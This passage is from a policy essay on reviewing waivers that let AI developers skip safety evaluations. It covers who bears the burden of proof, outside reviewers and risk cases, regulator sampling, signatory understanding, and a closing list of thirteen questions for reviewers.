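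The developer should bear the burden of proof because it is asking for an exception and holds the training records. Providers already bear this burden under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act. Nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous ability at all, so the reviewer should set the standard of proof in advance. When refusing a waiver, the reviewer should name the remaining defeater and the evidence that would answer it. If the two sides still disagree when the decision is due, the developer runs the test.

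An outside reviewer can find faults the developer has grown used to. The review of Google DeepMind's case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of work for one person. That is too slow for most waivers, but a waiver is much narrower, so reviewing it should take less time. The reviewers say that, with closer contact, they could have sent the case back early over problems they noticed almost immediately. A reviewer should therefore check the claim and its scope before spending time on the evidence.

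Independent review also requires access to the developer's information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. It proposes standard assurance levels that would show what a reader has to take on trust. If a reviewer saw only the developer's summary of the training data, for example, the waiver should record that.

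Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case", the strongest argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British military authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an opposing argument is useless. Google DeepMind's reviewers wrote three opposing arguments and used them to challenge assumptions on which the whole safety case depended. For a waiver, one page from someone whose job is to argue for running the test would probably be enough.

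A regulator can make its decision binding and can weigh harm to the public, but it may lack the staff to judge every update. It could instead set the rules, approve waivers for the most serious risks, and retest models under a random sample of the other waivers. If it checked one waiver in five this way, and a company had ten unsound waivers, there would be about an 89% chance that it checked at least one of them. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of approved safety cases, which would let a regulator trace a series of waivers back to the last full evaluation.

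For minor waivers with wide margins, the developer's own safety staff could decide, if they are independent of the product team. For severe risks, an outside reviewer should have to agree, and the regulator should be able to overrule both.

Whoever signs the waiver has to understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. They propose that decision-makers list what they don't understand and show that they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The team has designed tests for this but has not yet tried them on anyone. A simple version would be to ask the signatory to say, without notes, which finding would make them withdraw the waiver.

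### Questions for a reviewer

1. Which test would the company skip, and why did it fall due?
2. Which rule allows the waiver, and does it cover the company's own tests or only outside ones?
3. What exactly is the claim, for which version, product, users and dates?
4. Does the argument rely on inability, on restrictions, on similarity or on good behaviour? If it relies on restrictions, who can remove them?
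5. Why does the dangerous task need the thing that the model lacks, and could a user, a tool or another model supply it?
6. When was the last full evaluation, and would its methods still be good enough today?
7. What has changed since then, including changes that leave the weights alone?
8. Which doubts remain, and why is each one acceptable?
9. How large a chance of a problem would justify the test, and how does the company know that the real chance is lower?
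10. Which cheap check is most likely to prove the waiver wrong, and who chose its tasks?
11. If one part of the waiver fails, which other parts fail with it?
12. Who can withdraw the model, how quickly, and would they lose anything by doing so?
13. What is the best argument for running the test anyway?
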